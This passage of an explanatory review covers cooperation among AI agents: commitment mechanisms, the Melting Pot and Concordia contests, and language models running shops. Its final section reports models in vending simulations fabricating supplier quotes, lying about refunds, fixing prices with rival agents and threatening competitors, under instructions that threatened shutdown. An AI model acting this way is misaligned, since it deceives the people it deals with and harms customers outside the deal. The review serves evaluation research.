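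In the proof, players follow a plan that leads to the better outcome, and they return to the original equilibrium if anyone deviates. For example, they all propose the same good mediator, vote only for it, and defect if another wins. No player gains by proposing a different mediator, since everyone else would defect under it.

The theorem guarantees that a good equilibrium exists, but not that players will reach it. In the four dilemmas, it is still an equilibrium for everyone to reject any contract and defect. If Bill expects Rose not to sign, his own signature makes no difference. Christoffersen and colleagues' result is stronger on this point because it covers every subgame-perfect equilibrium of their game, but their design lets one proposer keep the whole gain.

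### How the mechanisms compared

The table below shows how far each game's average payoff rose from universal defection (0%) toward full cooperation (100%), calculated from Tewolde and colleagues' results.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
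| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

Contracts and mediation worked best overall, and the advantage of contracts came mostly from the public goods game. A contract can make contributing the best choice whatever the others do, while a mediator with the usual plan works only if all three players delegate. GPT-4o and Qwen often did not delegate. Repetition worked well in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game but lost much of its effect when partners changed every round.

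The ranking also depends on what stands in the way of cooperation. As a check, Tewolde and colleagues ran a Stag Hunt, in which players only have to trust each other to join in, and the order nearly reversed. Out of a possible 5 points, the models averaged 4.96 with the simpler form of reputation, 4.33 with contracts and 3.67 without any mechanism. Contracts did not solve the problem for GPT-4o and Qwen, perhaps because they added rules when the players needed only reassurance.

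The researchers then simulated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever model earned the most for itself. They started with equal shares of all six models and repeatedly increased the share of those that scored above average. Without a mechanism, this selection pushed the average from 7% down to 2%. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it rose to between 99% and 100%. (The simulation needs a score for each match-up, so it could not cover reputation, where partners keep changing.)

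This is good evidence that the mechanisms reward cooperation, since the models that did best for themselves were also the ones that sustained it. However, none of the models learned during the simulation. Selection mostly removed those that handled the mechanism badly, and there were only six models to select from, several of which already cooperated when it benefited them. Because universal defection is still an equilibrium, the outcome could depend on the starting mix, as with Piche and colleagues' choice between training methods.

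### Reputation and gossip

The reputation results are surprising because a good record often leads people to cooperate with strangers. Tewolde and colleagues mention an experiment in which people gave more under a form of indirect reciprocity than under direct reciprocity, but the language models did the opposite. The models defected 80–100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, and they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history.

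The models cooperated less when they saw the fuller record. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation tended to rise when the record covered fewer rounds and when further rounds were less likely, although a lower chance of further rounds should weaken the incentive to protect a reputation. A judge model found uncertainty about the other players' intentions in 58% of the explanations the models gave for their decisions under reputation. This is consistent with the models having trouble judging a partner from a complicated history, which is a simpler explanation than calculated selfishness.

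In real communities, reputations often spread through gossip, which can be false. A cheat can praise its allies and slander its victims, so listeners have to judge the speaker as well as the subject. Tewolde and colleagues' models had an easier task because the software gave them accurate records. If they could not sustain cooperation with those records, unreliable reports are unlikely to help.

In an earlier experiment described by Tewolde and colleagues, Vallinder and Hughes (2025) had language models play a repeated giving game with limited information about past rounds, but tested each model only with copies of itself. Pires and colleagues (2025) studied which social norms models use to judge whether someone deserves a good reputation, and whether those norms encourage cooperation. Building such norms into the system could make reputation more effective, but CoopEval leaves this for later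 work.

### Who enforces the agreement

In all these experiments the software carries out commitments perfectly, whereas outside a simulation somebody has to collect the promised payments. Christoffersen and colleagues note that their agents cannot "break" a contract, because it becomes part of the reward.

Suppose a lone defector in the cap game has to pay t only with probability e, because some defectors escape. The expected payment is then et, and cooperation dominates only if t is above 1/e. The penalty has to exceed 2 if it is enforced half the time, and 10 if it is enforced one time in ten. A defector who has just earned 3 may be unable to pay more than 10.

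The enforcer may also have its own interests. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) draws on experience with blockchains, shared ledgers that can hold self-executing contracts. The operators who decide the order of transactions can see what other traders are about to do and insert their own trades just before or after. An auctioneer who sees the bids can cheat in a similar way when the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. If the real bids are 100 and 60, the auctioneer can add a fake bid of 99, so the winner pays 99 instead of 60. An agent could also bribe a mediator to vouch for false information about the agent, and other agents might be unable to prove the fraud.

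Sun and colleagues argue for commitment devices that don't depend on trusting one party. One option is to use cryptography to prove that a program ran as promised. In 2023, such proofs could cover a network the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but made it run 10 to 20 times slower. Another option, which takes less computation, is to monitor agents and penalise cheats, but this fails when an agent can gain more from a single act of cheating than it loses to the penalty. They mention a loss of 20 million dollars from such cheating. Several of the researchers work for Flashbots and the Ethereum Foundation, which develop blockchain technology, so they have an interest in this kind of solution, but the weaknesses they describe in trusted mediators are real.

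### Which facts the agreement depends on

Perfect enforcement is no help if the enforcer gets the facts wrong. Suppose Bill and Rose's contract makes any player judged to have defected pay t to the other, and the judge misreads each player's action with probability ε, independently of the other. Bill expects to pay εt if he cooperates and (1 − ε)t if he defects. Defecting costs him an extra (1 − 2ε)t, so cooperation dominates only if

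t > 1/(1 − 2ε).

The penalty t has to exceed 2 if the judge is wrong a quarter of the time, and no penalty is large enough if the judge is wrong half the time. Some honest players now also have to pay other honest players for defections they did not commit.

Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem assumes that agents can see everything or, if they see only the resulting state, that this state reveals who departed from the plan. Cleanup meets the second condition if each agent has its own stretch of river to clean, but not if a dirty river could be anyone's fault. Sun and colleagues add that agents may lie to a mediator, which can then reach the wrong decision even if it follows its published rules exactly. Private information causes the same difficulty in bargaining, where a contract cannot make a price depend on the seller's true costs if only the seller knows them.

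Reputation depends on knowing who an agent is. Sun and colleagues warn that software agents can create false identities more easily than people can. An agent with a bad record could start again under a new name. Tewolde and colleagues' results suggest that this would work well, since their models treated newcomers better than partners who had just cooperated.

### Who gets to commit first

Committing first can give an agent an advantage. In the game of Chicken, a driver who locks the steering wheel first wins, and an agent that proposes the only contract can take the whole gain. Sun and colleagues expect agents to compete for this advantage, for example by flooding a network with traffic so that a mediator does not receive the others' commitments. This competition uses up resources and may prevent an agreement.

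Requiring consent limits the damage but does not remove it. Rose will sign any contract that gives her at least what she would get by refusing, so Bill gains by making refusal worse for her. Suppose he can first commit, without her consent, to sabotage that would cut her payoff without a contract from 1 to 0. Because of this threat, she will sign even if he charges a signing fee of 2 instead of 1, which leaves him with 4 and her with nothing.

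CoopEval's voting stage is a partial remedy because every model can make a proposal, so a contract that favours its author has to compete with fairer ones. Payoffs under contracts were still sometimes very unequal. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 point that everyone keeps when nobody contributes, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. Claude's results varied widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, which a partner who wrote the contract could exploit.

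### What an agent has to do for itself

While a good contract is in force, cooperating is the most profitable move, so any agent that can compare two payoffs will cooperate, even one that would betray its partner as soon as the contract lapsed. For example, Zhu and colleagues' trained agents almost always cooperated under a joint commitment, but without one their probability of cooperating fell to zero. They would also commit to a plan in which they defected while their partner cooperated, if the partner agreed to it.

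Tewolde and colleagues see this indifference to motives as an advantage. Their mechanisms are meant to work even among agents that care only about their own payoffs, so whoever runs a market does not have to rely on every developer to build a well-meaning agent. The average payoff in the table is the right measure for that purpose, but it is a poor measure of the agents, because a weak model can score well under a contract that a stronger one wrote.

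In the public goods game, 94% of the contracts that models proposed made contributing the best choice whatever the others did. In the trust game, where the two players have different roles, Claude's proposals made cooperation stable 83% of the time, compared with only 50–67% for the other models. GPT-4o did badly even when others had designed the mechanism. It sometimes recognised that delegating to the mediator was its best option but then chose at random anyway, to "stay unpredictable".

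## Melting Pot and Concordia: cooperation with unfamiliar partners

A well-designed contract lets an agent cooperate without knowing anything about its partner. When there is no such contract, the agent has to work out whether the others are generous, selfish or willing to reciprocate, and act accordingly. Agents that train only with copies of themselves get little practice at this, as the cross-play failures in Hanabi and Overcooked showed. Melting Pot and Concordia are test suites that pair agents with unfamiliar partners, mostly in mixed-motive settings. Melting Pot uses simple video games, while Concordia uses stories told in text.

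### Separating the rules from the partners

Building a new game for every test takes a lot of work. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) avoids most of this work by reusing the same games with new partners. Each test, called a scenario, combines a substrate with a background population. The substrate is the environment, including its map, objects and rules. The background population is a set of ready-made agents, or bots, that fill some of the places in the game.

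The agents under test can train in the substrate for as long as their designers like, but they don't meet the bots until the test. Their policies are fixed by then, so they can adapt only by responding to what they see during the game.

The researchers trained the bots by reinforcement learning. When no single reward would produce the behaviour they wanted, they trained several skills separately and wrote a short program to switch between them. One bot in Cleanup, for example, cleans the river only while other players are cleaning it.

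The first version of Melting Pot had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios, for 2 to 16 players. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 substrates and more than 250 scenarios. Some are zero-sum and some have a shared reward, but a clear majority have mixed motives.

### Resident and visitor modes

Leibo and colleagues give the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company cannot know whether its cars will be a small minority of traffic or most of it, and a driving style that works well for a few cars may cause trouble when most cars use it. Melting Pot therefore tests agents both as the minority and as the majority.

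In resident mode, the tested agents outnumber the bots, which shows whether a group keeps cooperating when a few outsiders, such as free riders, join it. In visitor mode, the bots outnumber the tested agents, which shows whether an agent can recognise the bots' conventions and adapt to them.

A scenario in the game Allelopathic Harvest shows what adapting can involve. Sixteen players tend 348 berry plants, which start out evenly divided among red, green and blue. Players can change the colour of unripe berries and eat ripe ones. A berry of a player's favourite colour is worth 2 points to that player, and any other berry is worth 1. At each step, an unripe berry ripens with probability

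5 × 10⁻⁶ × b,

where b is the number of berries of its colour. If nearly all the berries are unripe and there are 116 of each colour, about 348 × 5 × 10⁻⁶ × 116 = 0.2 berries ripen per step. If all 348 are the same colour, about 0.6 do, three times as many.

In the scenario, four tested agents that prefer red join twelve bots that plant green. The average berry is worth 4/3 points to these visitors when the colours are evenly mixed, and 1 point when every berry is green. But three times as many berries ripen in an all-green field, so the visitors can earn 3 ÷ 4/3 = 2.25 times as many points there. If they insist on planting red, they slow the harvest for everyone, including themselves. Their position is similar to Rose's in the concert game when Bill has already settled on Bach, since they would prefer a different convention but can't impose it. In a companion scenario the bots plant red,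 so the visitors do well even if they never adapt. Comparing the two scenarios helps to distinguish an agent that adapts from one that always plants the same colour.

Different partners can also reverse which behaviour pays. In the seven-player version of Cleanup, Agapiou and colleagues include the following scenarios, among others.

| Tested agents | Bots | What the tested agents should do |
|---|---|---|
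| 3 visitors | 4 altruists that clean and don't react to free riding | Eat apples and never clean |
| 3 visitors | 4 that switch between cleaning and eating every 200 steps | Clean while the bots eat |
| 4 residents | 3 free riders that never clean | Clean together, then return to the orchard in time to eat |
| 6 residents | 1 reciprocator that cleans if at least two others do | Keep at least two agents cleaning |

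An agent that never cleans does best when its partners are altruists, but it gets little when its partners are free riders and the rest of its own group never cleans either. Agapiou and colleagues argue that leaving the cleaning to the altruists is best for everyone's total score, because the altruists rarely eat and someone has to pick the apples. Even so, a high score in that scenario doesn't show whether an agent has understood its partners or simply always free-rides.

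Melting Pot also penalises a fixed division of labour. Suppose that in a group of seven trained agents, two always clean and five always pick apples. If a test draws four agents independently from this group, the probability that none of them cleans is (5/7)⁴, or about 26%. The first version also has a third mode, universalisation, which fills every place with copies of a single agent to test what would happen if everyone behaved that way. Seven copies of an apple picker would soon run out of apples because none of them would clean.

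### What the first tests found

The main score in Melting Pot is the average return of the tested agents, not counting the bots. To compare games with different point scales, the researchers convert it to

(agent's return − worst return)/(best return − worst return).

The worst return usually comes from an agent that acts at random, and the best from an agent trained directly on the test scenario.

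Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three learning methods. For the games that weren't zero-sum, they trained one version of each agent on its own reward and another on the group's average reward. In the Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky games, shared-reward agents using two of the methods scored about as well in training as their self-interested counterparts, but came closer to random play in the tests. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. The summed-reward agents in Trust-and-Split had the same weakness.

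In Cleanup, however, only shared-reward agents did significantly better than random. In Agapiou and colleagues' larger suite, shared-reward agents also did best in some other games, including versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the Stag Hunt, although self-interested agents did better overall. A successful agent would therefore have to adjust how selfishly it behaves to its circumstances. In the first version of the suite, the bots usually earned more with shared-reward partners in visitor mode, but the main score doesn't count the bots' earnings.

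The conversion to a common scale can also mislead. In the Coin Game, none of the learning methods produced cooperation, but all of them appeared to score well because random play did so badly. For example, if a random agent gets −90 and the best agent gets 10, a defector that gets 0 scores 90/100, or 0.9. In one set of kitchen scenarios based on Overcooked, the random agent beat all the trained ones because it stayed out of the way of competent bots.

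### The 2023 contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition on four Melting Pot games: Cleanup, Allelopathic Harvest, an eight-player prisoner's dilemma and a game about claiming territory. Teams could practise on 22 public scenarios. In the final evaluation, 23 teams faced 51 scenarios whose bots they could not inspect, and eight teams beat the best existing baseline.

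The winning entry used hand-written rules tailored to each game rather than learned behaviour, as Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond the high score*, a later analysis of the results. *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes rules of this kind from a team called Marlshmallows. In Cleanup, the team's agents line up along a wall, and at step 35 the two nearest the river become cleaners while the others in the line only pick apples. This divides the work among agents drawn at random, but only in a game whose rules the programmer already knows.

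In the territory game, the team's agents begin with a fixed routine of turns and shots. They treat any neighbour that doesn't perform it as an outsider and attack when they can reach it. The appendix also describes agents that lined up in Cleanup to recognise one another, started cleaning so that a reciprocating bot would join in, and then left the bot to clean while they ate.

These tactics worked because the contest ranked teams only by what their own agents earned. Trivedi and colleagues define cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals "in ways that also promote social welfare". They tried to choose scenarios in which achieving those goals and promoting social welfare go together, but an agent that recognises members of its own group can cooperate perfectly with them and still harm everyone else.

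Tešić and colleagues tried to find out which cooperative abilities the entries had. The contest's organisers had labelled each scenario with the abilities it called for, such as reciprocity or following conventions. The analysis kept seven of these labels and modelled an entry's expected score in a scenario as a product of seven factors, one for each label:

∏ⱼ [(1 − δⱼ)ρ + δⱼθⱼ].

Here δⱼ is 1 if the scenario has label j and 0 otherwise, θⱼ is the entry's ability for that label, and ρ is its base rate of success when the label is absent. Suppose an entry has a base rate of 0.95 and an ability of 0.6 for reciprocity. Its expected score is 0.95⁷, or about 0.70, in a scenario with none of the labels, and 0.95⁶ × 0.6, or about 0.44, in one labelled only with reciprocity.

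The higher-scoring entries tended to have higher base rates, while some lower-scoring ones were better at reciprocity and following conventions. Tešić and colleagues suggest that the leading teams may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward cooperation. A simpler explanation is that their agents were better at basic tasks such as finding apples, which would also raise the base rate. The labels were too crude to distinguish between these explanations. Some appeared in few scenarios, and others, such as "teaching" and "sanctioning", always appeared together, so no analysis could separate their effects. Tešić and colleagues also dropped the labels that were not associated with lower scores. Their results are reasonable evidence that a high contest score is a poor measure of reciprocity, but weaker evidence that teams deliberately exploited gaps in the test.

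### Moving the test into language

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest that applied the same approach to language models, held as part of the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Players in Concordia describe in ordinary language what they want to do, and a language model acting as game master decides what happens and what each player observes. The Cooperative AI Foundation, one of the contest's organisers, compares Concordia's worlds to tabletop role-playing games.

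All the agents ran on the same model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and could call it only a limited number of times per step. The teams wrote the surrounding code, which could store memories, do calculations or prompt the model about the other players' goals before the agent acted. The contest therefore compared ways of using the same language model.

The 197 participants had two months to practise on public scenarios, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. The organisers then tested the agents on 14 held-out scenarios from five environments. They changed the time, place, number of players and partners, and gave each character a life story that the teams could not see in advance, so an agent had to work for many different characters.

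| Environment | Situation | Where interests conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken or the Stag Hunt | Defecting can pay |
| Pub Coordination | Friends choose where to meet, and a pub may close unexpectedly | They prefer different pubs |
| Haggling | Two to four merchants bargain over fruit | Each wants a better price |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers decide each day whether to strike for higher pay | A worker who stays on the job still earns a wage |
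| State Formation | Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders | Each elder must also satisfy their own villagers |

The contest used both resident and visitor modes. Most partners gave the tested agents a chance to cooperate, but some did not, so an agent that trusted everyone would sometimes lose.

### Bargaining in Fruitville

Haggling takes place in a town called Fruitville, where merchants negotiate over several rounds. As in the haggling experiments described earlier, a merchant who demands too much may get no deal, so it has to judge how much each unfamiliar partner will concede.

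In one exchange from the contest, a seller called Maeve offers bruised apples. She says she paid two coins for each but asks for one and a half, and when the buyer offers one, she comes down to one and a quarter. If she did pay two coins, she is offering to lose 0.75 coins on every apple. That might still make sense if nobody would pay more for bruised fruit, or she might be bluffing about the cost. The language model that reviewed the exchange praised her flexibility and "cooperative intent" without mentioning the possible loss. Another merchant, Ivy, bargained politely and firmly but reached no deal, and the reviewer credited her with cooperative intent too.

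Smith and colleagues report that agents the reviewing model rated higher on traits such as fairness and consistency tended to earn higher returns across the contest. But Maeve's case shows that an agent can sound considerate while giving away its user's money, so a reviewer also needs to know what a deal was worth to each side.

### How the agents scored

The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0, the lowest possible score in each scenario, to 1, the highest. This score does not measure how often they cooperated. Averages varied widely between scenarios, approaching 0.9 in one.

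The comparison with the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational agent", is easier to interpret. Smith and colleagues found that only five entries did clearly better than the baseline, while most did about the same or worse. All of them used the same model, so most teams' extra code brought no clear benefit.

To see where agents struggled, the organisers labelled each scenario before the contest with the skills they expected it to require. The average agent's expected score was roughly 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a scenario was labelled as requiring persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Discouraging antisocial behaviour here means recognising uncooperative behaviour and punishing it appropriately.

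Labelling the scenarios in advance kept the organisers from fitting the labels to the results. But in their description of the five environments, only Reality Show is labelled for following conventions and only Pub Coordination for coordination. A low score on either ability could therefore come from something else that makes that environment difficult. The evidence on persuasion is somewhat stronger, because four of the five environments have that label and a separate analysis found that persuasion was the main ability that set the best agents apart from the baseline.

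The top entries then played against one another. Smith and colleagues sometimes count five finalists and sometimes six, probably because the results list five teams' agents and the baseline. The ranking changed considerably with the new partners. MegaMind, which chose among several "expert" personalities to suit the situation, had come first in the main evaluation. In the final it came last by the contest's main rating, behind even the baseline, and fourth by three other ranking methods. The winner, previously fourth, looked for common ground with the other players while tracking its own expected profit.

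Some teams again tried to recognise their own agents. Secret AIgent tried to detect copies of itself and cooperate with them, and Sherlock changed its strategy depending on whether it found copies of itself. They finished 20th and 23rd out of 26, including the baseline. Recognition may be harder in an unfamiliar story than in a game where agents can rehearse a fixed routine, though these entries could also have done badly for other reasons.

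### How far the Concordia results reach

Several teams told the organisers that their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios than in the final evaluation, probably because they had tuned their code too closely to the public examples. The held-out scenarios exposed this, as intended, so the low average does not measure the best that even this model could do. Smith and colleagues make the same point.

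The model also limited the contest. Participants complained that agents said one thing and did another, and Smith and colleagues report that the model sometimes produced no meaningful output. An agent that promises to strike and then goes to work might be deceiving its colleagues, or it might have lost track of what it said. The contest used a small model from 2024, which makes the second explanation more plausible than it would be for a stronger model. The average of 0.426 is therefore not an estimate of what current models can do. The contest was also entirely in text, so it did not test whether agents can read or use non-verbal cues.

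Cooperation would still be hard to define even with a better model. The organisers divided strategies into cooperative and uncooperative ones in advance, so they did not have to compare how much different players value an outcome. This division is fairly uncontroversial in the prisoner's dilemma. In Labor Collective Action, however, workers who strike are cooperating with one another against their boss. A worker who stays on the job lets down the strikers but may be keeping an agreement with the employer. The designers sided with the strikers by treating that worker as the defector, so an agent that sincerely favoured a compromise with the boss could lose points for it.

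## Agents that run businesses: honesty, deals and price-fixing

Fruitville's merchants bargain for only a few rounds, whereas an agent that runs a business works for weeks or months. It deals with suppliers, customers and competitors, and decides whom to write to and what to offer. Researchers have had language models run both real and simulated shops. The best-documented real shop lost money because its agent gave too much away. In simulations, several later models lied to suppliers and fixed prices with rivals.

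### Claude runs an office shop

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic let its language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The model's instructions were to make a profit, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set the prices and chatted with the customers, who were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and secretly played the wholesaler.

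Employees talked the model into handing out discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. Its steepest loss came from selling metal cubes for less than it had paid. When one employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where 99% of the customers were staff, the model called this an excellent point and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also missed easy profits, such as when a customer offered 100 dollars for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs 15 dollars online and the model only promised to keep the request in mind.

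The shop was very easy to exploit, much like the agents in Trust-and-Split that trained on summed rewards and kept giving up coins to greedy partners. Anthropic suspects the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests.

The model also made false statements. It told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and it claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. Neither statement helped the shop, and the first could only lose it money, so these were errors rather than deception.

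### Better tools and a manager

Anthropic's second report, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), covers later versions of the shop, which expanded to New York and London. These versions ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. The model now had access to the purchase cost of each item and could collect payment before ordering. Its prompt required it to research the price and delivery time before answering a request. Weeks with losses largely disappeared, and Anthropic counts the required procedures among the most effective changes.

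The researchers also added a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. However, the manager approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both give up the full price of an item, while a discount gives up only part of it. The manager and the shopkeeper ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots.

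It is hard to tell which change helped most because Anthropic altered the model, the tools and the prompts over the same months, and its employees were also getting tired of pressing for deals.

Employees who kept trying could still fool the agents. During a vote on a name for the manager, one employee claimed, without evidence, that everyone in their part of the organisation had voted the same way. The shopkeeper believed this without checking, just as GPT-OSS-120B accepted a partner's claim that scissors beat rock. After some further confusion, the shopkeeper announced that an employee called Mihir was now the chief executive. Another employee proposed a contract to lock in the price of onions months in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until a colleague told them that a US law from 1958 bans such contracts.

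By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven real machines with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). But real shops produce results slowly, and no two have the same customers, so most comparisons between models come from simulations.

### A simulated year of vending

In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, an agent starts with 500 dollars and runs a simulated vending machine for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent manages stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of them adversarial. TechFeed reports that one run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

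The instructions tell the agent to do whatever it takes to maximise that balance. Honesty and customer satisfaction affect the score only if they bring in money. If an agent promises a customer a refund and never pays it, its balance is higher by the full amount, unless the customer's anger costs it later sales.

In the multi-agent version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another, trade goods and send money. According to the instructions quoted in a set of notes titled *Andon Labs*, "only the most profitable agents" may continue after a year and the others will be shut down. An agent that takes this seriously has a reason to harm its rivals even when this earns it nothing, because its survival depends only on its rank. The instructions therefore move a mixed-motive game closer to pure conflict.

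### Suppliers, customers and competitors

The suppliers and customers in these tests are simulated, and the competitors are other language models, so the conduct described below cost no real person money.

Lies to suppliers are the easiest to identify because researchers can compare an agent's claims with the quotes it received. Inc., citing Andon Labs' findings, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 invented competing quotes to bargain a supplier down. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted less. Claude Opus 5 also fabricated quotes, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

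Claude Opus 4.8 was an exception. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports finding no deception by this model. But fraudsters could easily cheat it. It sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It also accepted prices roughly twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated.

Andon Labs lists lying about refunds among the practices it had seen in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, another Claude model. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 refunded customers only $8.54 across six Arena runs. That is a tiny sum for six simulated years, but it isn't enough to tell how many valid claims the model turned down.

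The agents' conduct toward competitors varied more. In a contest with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 emailed a rival to propose charging $2.50 for snacks and soda and $3 for water, and said another seller was already coordinating with it. Opus 4.6 also steered rivals toward expensive suppliers and kept its own cheap ones secret, according to Inc. Fable 5 planned to become a rival's wholesaler so it could dictate the rival's prices.

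In July 2026, Opus 5 competed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Across all runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. As in Diplomacy, these counts do not show whether an agent intended to keep an agreement when it made it.

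### When cooperation harms a third party

Collusion is an agreement among competitors not to compete, for example by fixing prices. Sellers who collude form a cartel. Collusion is a form of cooperation that harms outsiders, and it can have the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose Bill and Rose run neighbouring vending machines that sell the same drink, which costs them 1 dollar. Four customers each want one drink and value it at 2.50. They buy from the cheaper machine, or split evenly if the prices are equal. Bill and Rose agree to charge 2 dollars, so each sells two drinks and earns 2 × 1 = 2. If one of them secretly charges 1.75, that seller gets all four customers and earns 4 × 0.75 = 3, while the other earns nothing. If both undercut, the price falls to 1.50 and each earns 2 × 0.50 = 1. The customers' total payoff is four times the difference between 2.50 and the price they pay.

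| | Bill | Rose | Customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both keep the agreed price** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| **Only Bill undercuts** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| **Only Rose undercuts** | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| **Both undercut** | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

If only the two sellers count as players, keeping the agreement is a Pareto improvement on the price war, because each gets 2 instead of 1. It is no longer a Pareto improvement when the customers are included, because they pay the sellers' entire combined gain of 2. The harm can also exceed the sellers' gain. A fifth customer who valued the drink at 1.80 would not buy it at the agreed price, although it costs only 1 dollar to supply, so the 0.80 of value from that sale would be lost.

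The remedies that help Bill and Rose trade caps would also help them run a cartel. The sellers' payoffs are the same as in the cap game, so repeated play or a binding contract could keep both at 2 dollars. An evaluation that scored only the sellers' total would rate the cartel above the price war, 4 to 2, even though customers would prefer the price war.

Vending-Bench Arena gives sellers a private channel and many chances to retaliate. In one run described by Andon Labs, Opus 4.8 agreed to a rival's proposal and raised its prices for core drinks by about 34%, close to the rise from 1.50 to 2 dollars in the example. It also often threatened sellers who cut their prices, which served to keep prices high. It told one seller that it and its partner had "far deeper reserves" and would outlast that seller in a price war. The models colluded even though the simulated year has a known end, which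 in theory should make any cartel among purely selfish players collapse.

Counting the effect on customers also changes how we judge broken promises. If Bill breaks the price agreement, Rose loses 2, but the customers gain 1. The 11 truces that Opus 5 broke are evidence that its rivals could not rely on it, but where those truces kept prices up, breaking them may have saved the simulated customers money.

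### Motive, capability and instructions

Andon Labs' findings come from few runs. Fable 5 met Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in five Arena runs, and only Fable 5 ever proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude, and GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in ten.

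Fable 5 may also have colluded more in part because it sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did. After adjusting for this, Andon Labs found that Fable 5's rate of emails about coordination was still more than double Opus 4.8's.

The models' written reasoning offers some evidence about their motives. Fable 5 described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and later in the same run considered proposing it under the name "market stabilization", so ignorance does not explain its collusion. But both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 often showed that they knew they were in a simulation, and a model that expects no real person to suffer may behave differently in a real shop. When Opus 4.8 declined to collude, it tended to mention the risk of a penalty, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had mentioned ethics. Andon Labs infers that fear of consequences restrained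 Opus 4.8, which is plausible if the model's stated reasons were its real ones.

It is just as hard to separate ability from motive. Opus 4.8 earned much more at the "High" reasoning setting than at "Max", apparently because longer reasoning filled its memory and forced it to condense its records more often. A model might therefore break a promise simply because it no longer has a record of it. Misconduct did not reliably increase earnings either. Fable 5 finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena. Opus 5 led the single-agent test, averaging 11,182 dollars, but came second in the July Arena round with about 7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about 7,400, according to TechFeed.

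Anthropic's own documents are more favourable overall. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, a report published with the model, describes it as well aligned, with a rate of misconduct about as low as its predecessor's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview calls that model the best aligned the company had trained "by essentially all available measures". Yet Andon Labs found an early version of Mythos Preview "substantially more aggressive" in the Arena than Opus 4.6. These findings can all be true, because a model's average rate of misconduct across many kinds of test can be low even if it behaves badly in the one test where it is told to do whatever it takes and threatened with shutdown. The final version of Mythos Preview may also have differed from the early one.

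Project Vend's generous shopkeeper ran on older models than the ruthless vending agents, but it also had milder instructions and customers who were colleagues of the people running the experiment. The contrast therefore does not prove that newer models are greedier. Running one model in the same simulation under two sets of instructions, one of which forbids lying and price-fixing, would show how much of that behavior comes from the prompt. If the model obeyed the prohibition, its earlier behavior would look more like compliance with a harsh order than a fixed tendency to cheat.

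### Markets made up of agents

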